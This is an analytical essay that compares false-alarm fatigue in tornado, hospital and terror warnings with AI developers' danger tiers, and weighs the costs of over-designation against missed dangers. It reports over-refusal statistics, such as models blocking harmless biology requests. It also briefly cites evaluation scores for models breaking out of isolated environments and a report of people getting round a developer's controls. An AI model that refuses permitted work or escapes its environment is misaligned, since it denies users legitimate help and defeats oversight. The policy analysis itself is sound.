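About 75% of US tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019). In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used a regression model of US tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 to test whether tornadoes kill and injure more people in areas where a larger share of warnings are false alarms. Other things being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

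Forecasters later raised their threshold for issuing tornado warnings, although their skill had not changed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. They therefore issued fewer false alarms, but missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit despite these risks.

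The higher threshold saves lives only if enough additional people respond to the warnings. Suppose forecasters warn of 75% of tornadoes and 60% of the people they warn take shelter, so 45% of the people in danger take shelter. If the higher threshold means forecasters warn of only 65% of tornadoes, about 69% of the people they warn must take shelter to keep the same number of people safe.

Lim and colleagues found no sign of such an improvement. They surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and compared their answers with each county's warning record. Neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their estimates of the false-alarm ratio did not correlate with the actual ratio. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

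Lim and colleagues relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour, which may be too flattering. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not observe whether anyone took shelter, and a regression can't control for every difference between two areas. False alarms may well weaken people's response somewhat, but neither study suggests that people ignore tornado warnings altogether, even though three in four are false.

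Hospital alarms are far more frequent. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research in which intensive care patients averaged 950 to 987 alarms a day each, or about one every 90 seconds. If a nurse with two patients spent 20 seconds on each alarm, this would take up nearly half of her time, so she would have to ignore some alarms even if she trusted them all.

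*Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that nurses sometimes ignore alarms or turn them off when they shouldn't, and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, attributed fatal incidents to alarm fatigue. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* mentions 566 alarm-related deaths reported by the FDA. That total alone doesn't show how many patients died because staff had grown used to false alarms, rather than because equipment was faulty or badly set up.

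Researchers also disagree about how many hospital alarms are false. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives a range of 86% to 99.5%, but in the study with nearly 1,000 alarms a day, only 15.3% were classed as false and 70.8% as valid. Part of the difference probably comes from how they define a false alarm. If a patient's oxygen level drops and recovers within seconds, the alarm is accurate but the nurse has nothing to do. Similarly, an AI safety classifier that flags a virologist's question about a dangerous virus has identified the subject correctly, but the developer may have no reason to act.

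### What people say about alarms

*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites findings that 75% to 79% of intensive care nurses have alarm-related stress and sleep problems. *Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses* pooled a small number of studies and found a correlation of 0.55 between alarm fatigue and burnout. These survey findings are good reasons to have fewer alarms, but they don't show that nurses respond to alarms more slowly.

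The evidence on America's terror alerts is also mostly about attitudes. After the attacks of September 2001, the government introduced a five-colour scale: green, blue, yellow, orange and red. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel to Homeland Security* reported that the government changed the level 17 times between 2002 and 2006 but never lowered it to green or blue. On 2 November 2010, the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) web page still showed yellow for the country and orange for air travel.

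A task force that reviewed the system in 2009 found public indifference at best and, at worst, "a disturbing lack of public confidence in the system", according to a passage quoted in Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow*. Its members disagreed about whether to abolish the colours, but they wanted blue to be the normal level if the government kept them. They also recommended three levels instead of five, according to *Report Recommends Simpler Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009), which mentions complaints that officials had used the alerts as a political tool. By December 2010 the Department of Homeland Security wanted to replace the colours with more specific warnings, according to Security Magazine's *Homeland Security May End Color Coded Alert System* (2010). It dropped the colours in 2011.

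The Heritage Foundation's *National Terrorism Threat Level* argues that constant yellow and orange alerts desensitised the public. This is plausible but would be hard to test because the colours came with no specific instructions for the public. It was also hard to tell which alerts were false, since a quiet month at orange could mean that there had been no threat or that the extra security had worked. Developers face the same uncertainty when nobody misuses a model they have designated as dangerous.

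### How far the danger labels have spread

The table lists major releases by OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind classifies its models under a separate scheme.

| Date | Model | Biology and chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 | No tier in Anthropic's policy |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High | Below High |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (thinking version) | High | Below High |
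| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High | High |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | CB-1 | No tier |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High | High |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | CB-1 safeguards | No tier |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | High | Critical |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 | No tier |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Unconfirmed, probably at least CB-1 | No tier |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Unconfirmed, probably at least High | Unconfirmed |

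All nine releases with a confirmed biology tier have a danger label, in some cases because the developer could not rule the danger out. This is not very surprising, because the models were among the most capable of their time. Smaller models are better evidence of how far the labels have spread.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 without ASL-3. By October 2026, Anthropic (2026) was treating all three of its 5.5 models as CB-1, including Haiku 5.5, a small model for high-volume work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the whole GPT-5.6 family as High in both biology and cybersecurity, from Sol, the flagship, to Luna, the cheapest. In August, OpenAI made a version of Luna the default for free ChatGPT users. The High cybersecurity label had spread from a specialised programming model to the free chatbot in six months.

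There are exceptions. OpenAI classified its open-weight gpt-oss models as below High in August 2025, and it has not classified any GPT-5.6 model as High in AI self-improvement.

### How much a label tells people

Information theory has a measure of how well a label separates one model from another. If a share p of models have the label, learning whether a particular model has it provides, on average, this many bits of information:

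−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

| Share of models with the label | Information, in bits |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 100% | 0 |

The terror alert lost information in the same way. Five equally common colours would have provided about 2.3 bits, but a scale that nearly always shows one of two colours provides at most slightly more than 1 bit.

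OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 families include six models with published tiers: GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, and GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna. All six are High in biology, so the biology label doesn't distinguish them. In cybersecurity, five are High and one is Critical, so the cybersecurity label provides 0.65 bits of information.

The formula doesn't show whether a label is correct. Labels assigned by coin toss would also carry 1 bit each, though they would reveal nothing about danger. A label that applies to every model can still be useful, since a regulator can learn from it that they all need safeguards, but it doesn't help the regulator decide which model to examine first.

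Models with the same label can differ a great deal. These results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Test | GPT-6 Luna (High) | GPT-6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits for recently disclosed flaws | 0% | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| Finding flaws in the software that runs JavaScript | 34.2% | 66.3% | 85.4% |
| Breaking out of isolated environments | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

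The Critical label does identify an unusually capable model here, but the High label doesn't show that Sol is about twice as good as Luna at finding flaws.

Anthropic varies its safeguards within a tier. It gave Opus 5.5 the broad biology safeguards it had developed for Fable 5, but gave Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 the narrower ones it used on Opus 5. All three models are CB-1 and not CB-2, so the tier provides none of the about 0.92 bits of information needed to tell which of the two sets a model has. A biologist choosing a model would learn more from a list of its safeguards than from its tier.

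### The EU's computing threshold

Legal tiers can inflate too. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. Developers of such models have extra duties. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found that by July 2024 only one model available in the EU had officially exceeded this threshold, though several others had probably exceeded it too.

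Epoch AI's later list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models above the line and 22 more that might be above it. Kumar and Manning (2025) predicted in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that there would be between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Some of those models may never reach the EU market, so fewer would fall under the Act.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly. Raising the threshold alone wouldn't solve the problem for long, because if training compute for leading models doubles every six months, it grows tenfold in about 20 months. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) predicted about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its two alternative scenarios for 2030 gave 61 and 528.

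A threshold could instead move with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning estimated that this would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which a regulator could realistically examine. But a model does not become less dangerous when someone trains a larger one, so a model that can help a novice make a weapon needs safeguards however it ranks against other models.

A fixed compute threshold also covers increasingly capable models as training methods improve. Epoch AI's estimates of this improvement range from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. At three times a year, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 would be about as capable as one trained with 27 times as much compute in 2025. A growing list of covered models therefore doesn't prove that the EU is treating harmless models as dangerous.

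### Better models or looser labels?

The same explanation could apply to the developers' tiers. If a fixed threshold marks a real danger and models keep improving, nearly every new model will eventually cross it. The label would then be less useful for telling models apart, even though the developers had not over-designated any of them.

Suppose a developer has ten models in 2025. Two of them are above the threshold, and it designates three. A year later, eight of its ten models are above the threshold, and it designates all ten. Outsiders see that designations rose from three to ten, but not that six of the seven extra designations come from better models and only one from an additional error.

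There is good evidence that small models have become more capable. On Anthropic's automated tests for CB-1, Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as or higher than Sonnet 5, a larger model from four months earlier. GPT-6 Luna scored 49.1% on virology troubleshooting, well above OpenAI's 31% threshold for High.

But some of the spread probably comes from a lower bar. Luna was above the line on only two of OpenAI's four biology tests.

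| Test | Line for High | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 49.1% | 50.6% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 38.6% | 45.3% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 34.9% | 44.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | 69.2% | 79.2% |

A year earlier, OpenAI had classified gpt-oss-120b as below High after training it to be dangerous. That model and Luna were on different sides of the line on only one of these tests, which covered unpublished protocols. Luna was two points above the line, well within the test's margin of error of about 13 points. OpenAI considers more than these scores, but its decisions about the two models are hard to reconcile. If anything, it should have been more cautious about gpt-oss-120b, because that model is open-weight.

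Developers also have a practical reason to give a small model the same label as larger models in the same family. Anthropic used only automated tests to check Haiku 5.5 for biological danger, because the model was not at the frontier. Showing that it was below CB-1 might have required expensive trials with people, whereas the safeguards already existed.

The label still affects users. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Luna refused 4.2% of harmless biology requests, up from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna. It also handled 1.5% of severely dangerous requests unsafely, down from 5.4%. The extra refusals are justified only if Luna can actually help someone build a weapon.

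A developer could find out how much of the label's spread comes from better models by running the same tests on old and new models under the same conditions. The tests would have to be hard enough not to saturate, and the developer would have to publish the threshold for each one. If small models released in 2026 did as well as the flagships designated in 2025, the wider use of the label would be justified.

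### Adding more tiers

Adding a higher tier helps distinguish between models only once some of them reach it. OpenAI's Critical tier now separates Astra from the company's other models in cybersecurity. But no GPT-6 model with a published result is Critical in biology, and none of Anthropic's 5.5 models is CB-2, so those tiers do not yet distinguish between these models.

Many models may eventually reach the higher tier too. OpenAI's free default model was High in cybersecurity six months after GPT-5.3-Codex. If Critical spread at the same speed, the free default would be Critical by about March 2027. OpenAI might then have to add a third tier or make Critical harder to reach, as Anthropic did with CB-2.

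Every tier needs a description of the danger, tests, a threshold and a set of safeguards. To test for the Critical tier in biology, OpenAI uses four specialised tasks, including predicting how changes to the shell of a virus used in gene therapy affect its assembly. The company already has two tiers in each of three areas, which gives it six thresholds to justify, and a third tier in each area would raise that to nine.

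With more tiers, more models also fall close to a boundary. Suppose models' abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a test can be wrong by up to 5 points. With one boundary, at 50, about 10% of models are close enough for the test to put them in the wrong tier. With four boundaries, at 20, 40, 60 and 80, about 40% are. An error matters less if the safeguards on either side of a boundary are similar, but then the extra tier has little benefit.

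The terror alert system had five levels and the task force thought three would be enough, which is a warning against having too many tiers. Developers could avoid some of the complexity by keeping two tiers and publishing each model's safeguards and its scores on the relevant tests. The tier would determine the minimum protection, and regulators could use the scores to decide which models to look at first. They might need confidential access to the more sensitive biology scores.

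### Who has to respond to the alarm

Unlike most public warnings, AI tiers can work even if the public ignores them. In *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, Schneier makes a similar distinction between the colour-coded alerts and DEFCON, the US military's scale of readiness. Military units have specific things to do whenever the DEFCON level changes, while the public could only respond to the colours by worrying or following nonsensical advice to buy plastic sheeting and duct tape.

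OpenAI's and Anthropic's tiers are more like DEFCON, in that a model at High or CB-1 gets filters and tighter security whatever its users think of the label. Repeated false alarms also don't make a safety classifier less likely to flag the next case. Many customers may not notice the tier at all. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a guide for developers, sets out to cover what each new model is for, what it costs and how much text it can handle. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index lists system cards without giving the tiers.

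Public fatigue could still matter indirectly. Voters who have heard too many warnings may not support regulation, and a hospital may be slow to install a security fix if every new model comes with an alarming announcement. Nobody seems to have tested either effect for AI.

The hospital evidence is more relevant to the people who review alarms inside AI companies, who can be overwhelmed even if they never lose trust in the system. In the example at the start of this section, the test produced 585 alarms, of which 90 were true. If a team has time to review only 300 of them and can't tell which are the most serious, it will find about 46 of the true ones. The company would then detect about 46% of dangers, even though the test detects 90%.

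Companies' review teams could reduce this problem by adjusting alarms for particular kinds of work, much as nurses can set alarm limits for individual patients. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which training that included such adjustments reduced both false alarms and alarm fatigue. The US weather service made a similar change when it replaced county-wide tornado warnings with warnings for the area a storm threatens. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* calculated that Americans spent 234 million hours a year under warnings in the old system, at a cost of $2.7 billion.

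They could also measure alarm fatigue directly. In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) combined a questionnaire with video of nurses responding to alarms in a neonatal intensive care unit. An AI company could similarly ask reviewers whether they trust its alerts, then insert realistic test alerts and record how long the reviewers take to respond. If response times grew as false alarms increased, the company would have evidence of alarm fatigue before reviewers missed a real danger.

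## Who pays for each error, domain by domain

A developer that wrongly restricts a model's help with biology harms biologists and the patients who might have benefited from their work. Wrongly clearing a model that can help someone start a pandemic mostly harms people who have never used the model. The harms are distributed differently in cybersecurity, automated AI research and persuasion, so a standard of evidence that is sensible in one domain may be much too high or too low in another.

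### How large the losses could be

For biology, the most solid figure is the world's lost output from COVID-19, which a United Nations department put in the trillions of dollars. Karnofsky (2024) cites it in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* and thinks an attack planned with AI's help could plausibly do as much damage. He is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The COVID-19 figure doesn't show how likely AI is to cause a pandemic.

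GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by Luca Righetti, also estimates the probability, using historical cases, expert judgement and forecasting. Suppose AI increased the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also did well in a study of the other steps of an attack. Righetti concludes that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, which he equates with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage. If those figures describe the 0.5-point increase, they imply about 2 million deaths and $24 trillion in damage per epidemic.

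Righetti's estimate depends on an uplift that nobody has demonstrated. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices using AI models from mid-2025 did no better than novices using the internet. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) lists reasons uplift is hard to measure, including uncertain biological data and differences between environments.

Estimates of past cyber damage are better. Large attacks have done tens of billions of dollars of damage in some years, but many years have had no such attacks, and in 2024 the trend seemed to be downward. Karnofsky puts the damage from NotPetya, a 2017 malware attack, at $10 billion, so Righetti's scenario is equivalent to 12 NotPetyas a year. NotPetya would have had to do at least 20 times as much damage to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm on financial damage alone.

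| Loss | Estimate | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19's economic damage | Trillions of dollars | Solid as an order of magnitude |
| NotPetya | About $10 billion | Fairly solid estimate of a real event |
| Cyberattacks, if AI made powerful exploits far more common | Tens of billions of dollars a year | Guess based on past attacks |
| Additional epidemics started by lone terrorists with AI | $120 billion or 10,000 deaths a year | Guess that assumes a large uplift |
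| Manipulated elections | No useful figure | Unknown |
| Automated AI research that gets out of control | No useful figure | Unknown |
| Research lost to blocked biology requests | No published figure, it seems | Unknown |

Nobody has estimated how much research is lost to filters, which is a serious gap. Anthropic admits it knew that Fable 5's original filters would frustrate legitimate biologists, but it has not said how much work they lost. Suppose 100,000 biologists each lose 1% of their working time to filters, and each biologist's work is worth $1 million a year to society. The loss would be $1 billion a year. If the filters would prevent half of the damage in Righetti's scenario, or $60 billion a year, they would be worthwhile if the scenario's probability was above about 1.7%. If biologists lost 10% of their time, the probability would have to be above about 17%. Nobody knows whether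 1% or 10% is closer to the truth, and the answer could change whether the filters are worth using.

Lost research can also lead to deaths. A one-month delay to a treatment that saves 10,000 people a year would lead to about 830 deaths, roughly the number of expected deaths from an 8% chance of one year in Righetti's scenario.

### The four domains compared

| | Biology | Cyber | Automated AI research and autonomy | Persuasion |
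|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Size of harm from a miss** | Possibly millions of deaths and trillions of dollars, but rarely | Billions of dollars, possibly often | Unknown, and could increase the other dangers | Unknown |
| **Who suffers it** | Anyone in any country | Users of vulnerable software | Other companies at first, possibly everyone later | Voters and anyone else who is deceived |
| **Can it be undone?** | No | Partly: firms can restore systems but not secrets | Hard to undo once a model has escaped or a rival has stolen it | Opinions mostly drift back within months, but an election result stands |
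| **How soon someone would notice** | Perhaps years, until an attack | Minutes to months | Months | Possibly never |
| **Who bears over-designation** | Biologists, doctors, students and patients | Security teams and programmers | Mostly the developer | Charities, campaigners and ordinary users |
| **Can over-designation reduce safety?** | Yes, by slowing work on vaccines and treatments | Yes, directly, by hindering defenders | Yes, if a careful developer falls behind a careless one | Yes, if only rule-breakers use the tools |
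| **Cost of narrow safeguards** | Low: about 1% more computing and 0.05% of requests refused | Moderate: attackers and defenders need much of the same code | Moderate: OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing that monitored models use | Unclear, because no good narrow safeguard exists |

Biology has the worst potential harm and, for now, the least burdensome narrow safeguards, so there is good reason to act on weak evidence there. Developers also get the least feedback in biology. Even if the chance of such an epidemic is 0.6% a year, there is a 94% chance that none will happen in a decade, so a developer that wrongly cleared a model would probably see nothing wrong. Smaller, more frequent harms are easier to learn from. In Karnofsky's example of fraud, early losses could lead banks to spend more on detection before the total damage became very large.

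Biology filters have small drawbacks, but they don't prevent all harm. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that most specialised biological design tools are open source and lack guardrails. If ordinary AI agents become able to run these tools for novices, a filter on one company's chatbot will prevent less of the harm.

Karnofsky noted in 2024 that both OpenAI and Anthropic banned political persuasion, so a highly persuasive model might mainly help campaigns willing to break the rules. Allowing everyone to use it for persuasion would remove that advantage but make it easier to turn money into political power. He therefore thinks that reaching a persuasion threshold should first lead to a closer review of how the model persuades people and which views it favours. Such a review would be much less restrictive than a broad filter.

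Automated AI research has the widest range of possible outcomes. Karnofsky estimates that a model able to replace top researchers could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands of them, compared with the few hundred at each leading developer in 2024. The results could include new medicines, new weapons, or a company or country that suddenly becomes far more powerful than the rest. These outcomes are too speculative to quantify usefully, but a false negative here could affect every other column of the table.

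### Who bears the losses

A developer that wrongly classifies a capability as dangerous loses sales, computing power and time. If it misses a danger, it can lose at most its own value, however much damage results. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that Anthropic is preparing for a stock market listing of potentially $2 trillion. If the company is worth that much, its owners could lose at most about 8% of the $24 trillion cost of one epidemic implied by Righetti's figures. The damage from a cyberattack on the scale of NotPetya would equal 0.5% of the company's value, so Anthropic could pay for all of it.

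Customers put up with interruptions and worse answers, but many can switch to another supplier. This gives developers more reason to listen to programmers, who are a large share of the market, than to virologists.

Researchers without verified access are worse off. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers", but it offers looser ones only to select institutions with service agreements. Much of the affected work is ordinary medicine. Anthropic's examples are live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen, and captopril, a blood pressure drug that came from research on snake venom.

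Anthropic also has a conflict of interest. It has built a biology laboratory and plans to run drug programmes, though a spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. If its scientists can use models that outside biologists can't, a broad filter gives the company a head start. There is no public evidence that this has influenced its filters, and approved outsiders can also get less restricted access.

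Small firms pay more per employee for the same verification process. If preparing an application and the required security controls costs $20,000, a company of 1,000 people pays $20 per employee, while a company of 10 pays $2,000.

Users outside the US can lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to their conduct. When the US government lifted its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, ERP Today's *life sciences AI* reported that Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved US organisations. A hospital elsewhere would be just as exposed to an attack that used a model like Mythos 5, but it could not use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in its own software, and it has no vote on the American rules.

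In biology, the public bears most of the harm from a false negative, and a false positive deprives it of treatments that blocked researchers would have developed. It has almost no say in either decision. Karnofsky wants public input on which potential catastrophes justify expensive precautions, because the answer depends partly on people's values. Raman and colleagues recommend that companies and governments set thresholds together with various other groups. There is no agreed way to do this yet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists decisions about acceptable risk among the field's unresolved problems.

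### Why a developer's bar differs from society's

In the earlier example, a miss causes a loss of 99 and an over-designation causes a loss of 1, so society's bar is 1%. Suppose the developer bears all of the loss from an over-designation but only a tenth of the loss from a miss, or 9.9. Its own bar is then 1 / (1 + 9.9), or 9.2%.

At a probability of 5%, designating the model has an expected loss of 0.95 for both society and the developer. Clearing it has an expected loss of 4.95 for society but only about 0.5 for the developer. A developer that considers only its own interests will clear the model, which raises society's expected loss by 4.

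More generally, if the decision-maker bears a share a of the cost of an over-designation and a share b of the cost of a miss, its bar is

aF / (aF + bM)

| Decision-maker | Share of over-designation borne | Share of miss borne | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Developer in the example | 100% | 10% | 9.2% |
| Developer that expects to escape nearly all the blame | 100% | 1% | 50% |
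| Developer whose users bear most of the burden | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Regulator blamed almost entirely for disasters | 1% | 50% | 0.02% |

A developer's threshold for designating a model depends only on the ratio between its share of the harm from false positives and its share of the harm from false negatives. A developer that bears a tenth of each will make the same choice as society, even though it ignores nine-tenths of the consequences. A developer that passes nearly all the burden of its filters to its users will designate models too readily, even if it would also escape most of the blame for a catastrophe.

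This suggests that developers are likely to err in different directions in different domains. In AI research, the developer bears most of the burden of its own safeguards and little of the potential harm, so it is likely to set the bar for calling a capability dangerous too high. In biology, users bear much of the burden, so the developer could set the bar too low. Cybersecurity is probably in between, because companies that need security work are valuable customers and complain loudly.

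The cases fit this pattern fairly well. Anthropic put Opus 4 under ASL-3 on inconclusive biological evidence, but may have taken almost four months to declare that it had crossed its AI research threshold. However, a developer that cared only about the public might have done the same, because slowing research is a much greater sacrifice than adding narrow biology filters. OpenAI's handling of Astra fits less well, since the company designated the model Critical and accepted long delays to its own research. A few cases at two companies can't show how much self-interest affects these decisions.

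### Pressures to over-designate

**Publicity.** Customers and investors take a frightening label as a sign that a model is powerful. Critics have accused OpenAI of seeking this kind of publicity since GPT-2. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's September 2026 report on possible weapons research met some scepticism and came out while the company was preparing to sell shares.

The timing is weak evidence of a publicity motive, because Anthropic publishes warnings often and was preparing its listing for months. The report also described people getting round Anthropic's controls, which reflects badly on the company. A company that wants publicity can call a model dangerous in an interview and avoid the filters, delays and angry customers that designation brings. Anthropic could also easily have declared that its models had reached CB-2 if it mainly wanted alarming labels, but it raised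 the threshold instead. Publicity probably influences how companies describe dangers more than it influences which models they designate.

A company that expects lawsuits after a disaster has a reason to add safeguards early. OpenAI takes the possibility of lawsuits seriously enough to support SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would protect developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms." PPC Land reports that State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February 2026. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the protection would apply only if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion.

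But fear of liability can also discourage a company from designating a model as dangerous. If the company recorded a finding that the model could help build a weapon, anyone who later sued it over such a weapon could use the finding as evidence. Without the finding, the company could argue that it had not known. Its lawyers might therefore recommend adding the filters without applying the label, or not running the test that would show whether the model has the capability.

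Regulators may fear blame for an attack, whose victims people can count, more than blame for delaying a drug, because nobody can identify the patients who would have survived if it had arrived a year earlier. An official who expects blame only for the attack will restrict too much. The US government's decision to stop access to Fable within hours, on evidence it never published, is consistent with this fear.

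The controls lasted less than three weeks and drew objections from security experts and senators, which is evidence against that claim. Officials can evidently be blamed for a restriction when it is sudden and affects many people. A narrow filter that blocks a few thousand biologists for years would attract much less attention. Public agencies also don't always lean towards caution, as American forecasters' higher threshold for tornado warnings shows.

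### Liability and insurance

If a developer had to pay for all the damage from a miss, its bar in the example would fall from 9.2% to society's 1%. Such liability might work reasonably well for cyberattacks, because a large developer could pay for one on the scale of NotPetya. Victims would still have to prove that the attack depended on a particular model, which is difficult if the attacker used several models or left no records. Liability is less useful for pandemics, because the damage could be many times what any company owns. It is nearly useless for persuasion if nobody can identify the victims.

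SB 3444 would make the problem worse for the largest disasters by reducing the developer's share of the loss. A developer that was careless but not reckless could be liable for $900 million of property damage, but might not be liable for $1.1 billion. Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that the bill was markedly weak and unlikely to pass. A rival bill, SB 3261, would require developers to report incidents that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people, and make them liable for certain harms to children.

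Full liability for misses could also make developers too cautious if they still bore little of the loss from wrongly blocking safe models. A developer that bore all of the loss from a miss but only 5% of the loss from wrongful blocking would restrict any model with at least a 0.05% (one in 2,000) chance of being dangerous.

Insurance could turn a small chance of disaster into a regular bill for the developer. Suppose an insurer covers the first $10 billion of damage from an epidemic, and a model adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of one. Ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit, the fair premium for the added risk is $50 million a year. Better safeguards that cut the added risk by 80% would lower the premium by $40 million a year, so the developer would have a reason to spend up to that much on them.

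The insurer would have to estimate the risk from the same poor evidence as everyone else. $10 billion is about 0.04% of the $24 trillion loss, so the premium would reflect only a tiny part of the harm. If the premium didn't depend on the quality of the safeguards, insurance would protect the developer's finances without making anyone safer. Ziosi and colleagues similarly leave risk transfer out of their discussion of mitigation because it doesn't itself reduce harm. A government could require more cover. It could also insure losses above a certain level, but taxpayers would then bear the largest ones.

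### Auditors, access and help for blocked users

Outside auditors have less to lose than the developer if a model turns out to need expensive safeguards, but their own incentives can also bias them. An auditor paid by the developer may want to keep its client, while an independent one may fear being blamed for clearing a model that later causes a disaster. Neither is likely to be blamed if unnecessary safeguards prevent someone from developing a medicine. Auditors could partly correct for this by estimating both errors, including the harm that safeguards do to legitimate users.

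Trusted access also reduces the burden on blocked users, and Anthropic now offers it to security teams and life scientists, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a biology access programme the company developed with the US government. The partnership may help with vetting, but it could make access for scientists abroad depend on American foreign policy. Developers could reduce the burden on small firms and independent researchers by letting universities, professional bodies or open-source foundations vouch for them, though each extra route would give impostors another way to gain access.

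Developers could also publish the error rates of their safeguards. Anthropic says its August update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%, but doesn't say what share of biologists' harmless requests the filters had blocked before. The update would have lowered that share to 12% if it had been 80%, or to 3% if it had been 20%. A useful report would give the share of harmless requests blocked separately for biologists, security workers and everyone else, together with the share of dangerous requests missed. Companies could still make these figures look better by choosing easy test requests or a convenient definition of "harmless", so an outside body should choose the test.

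Anthropic offers up to $50,000 in credits per research project and a team plan for academic and nonprofit laboratories. This support is useful, but credits do little for a virologist whose questions the model won't answer. Refunds and quick human review for wrongly blocked requests would help more directly and shift more of the filters' cost to the developer. But attackers would also use refunds to test the filters cheaply and reviews to find out why a request had failed. A developer could limit reviews to verified users and give only a yes or no, but this would again exclude researchers without verified access, who most need the help.
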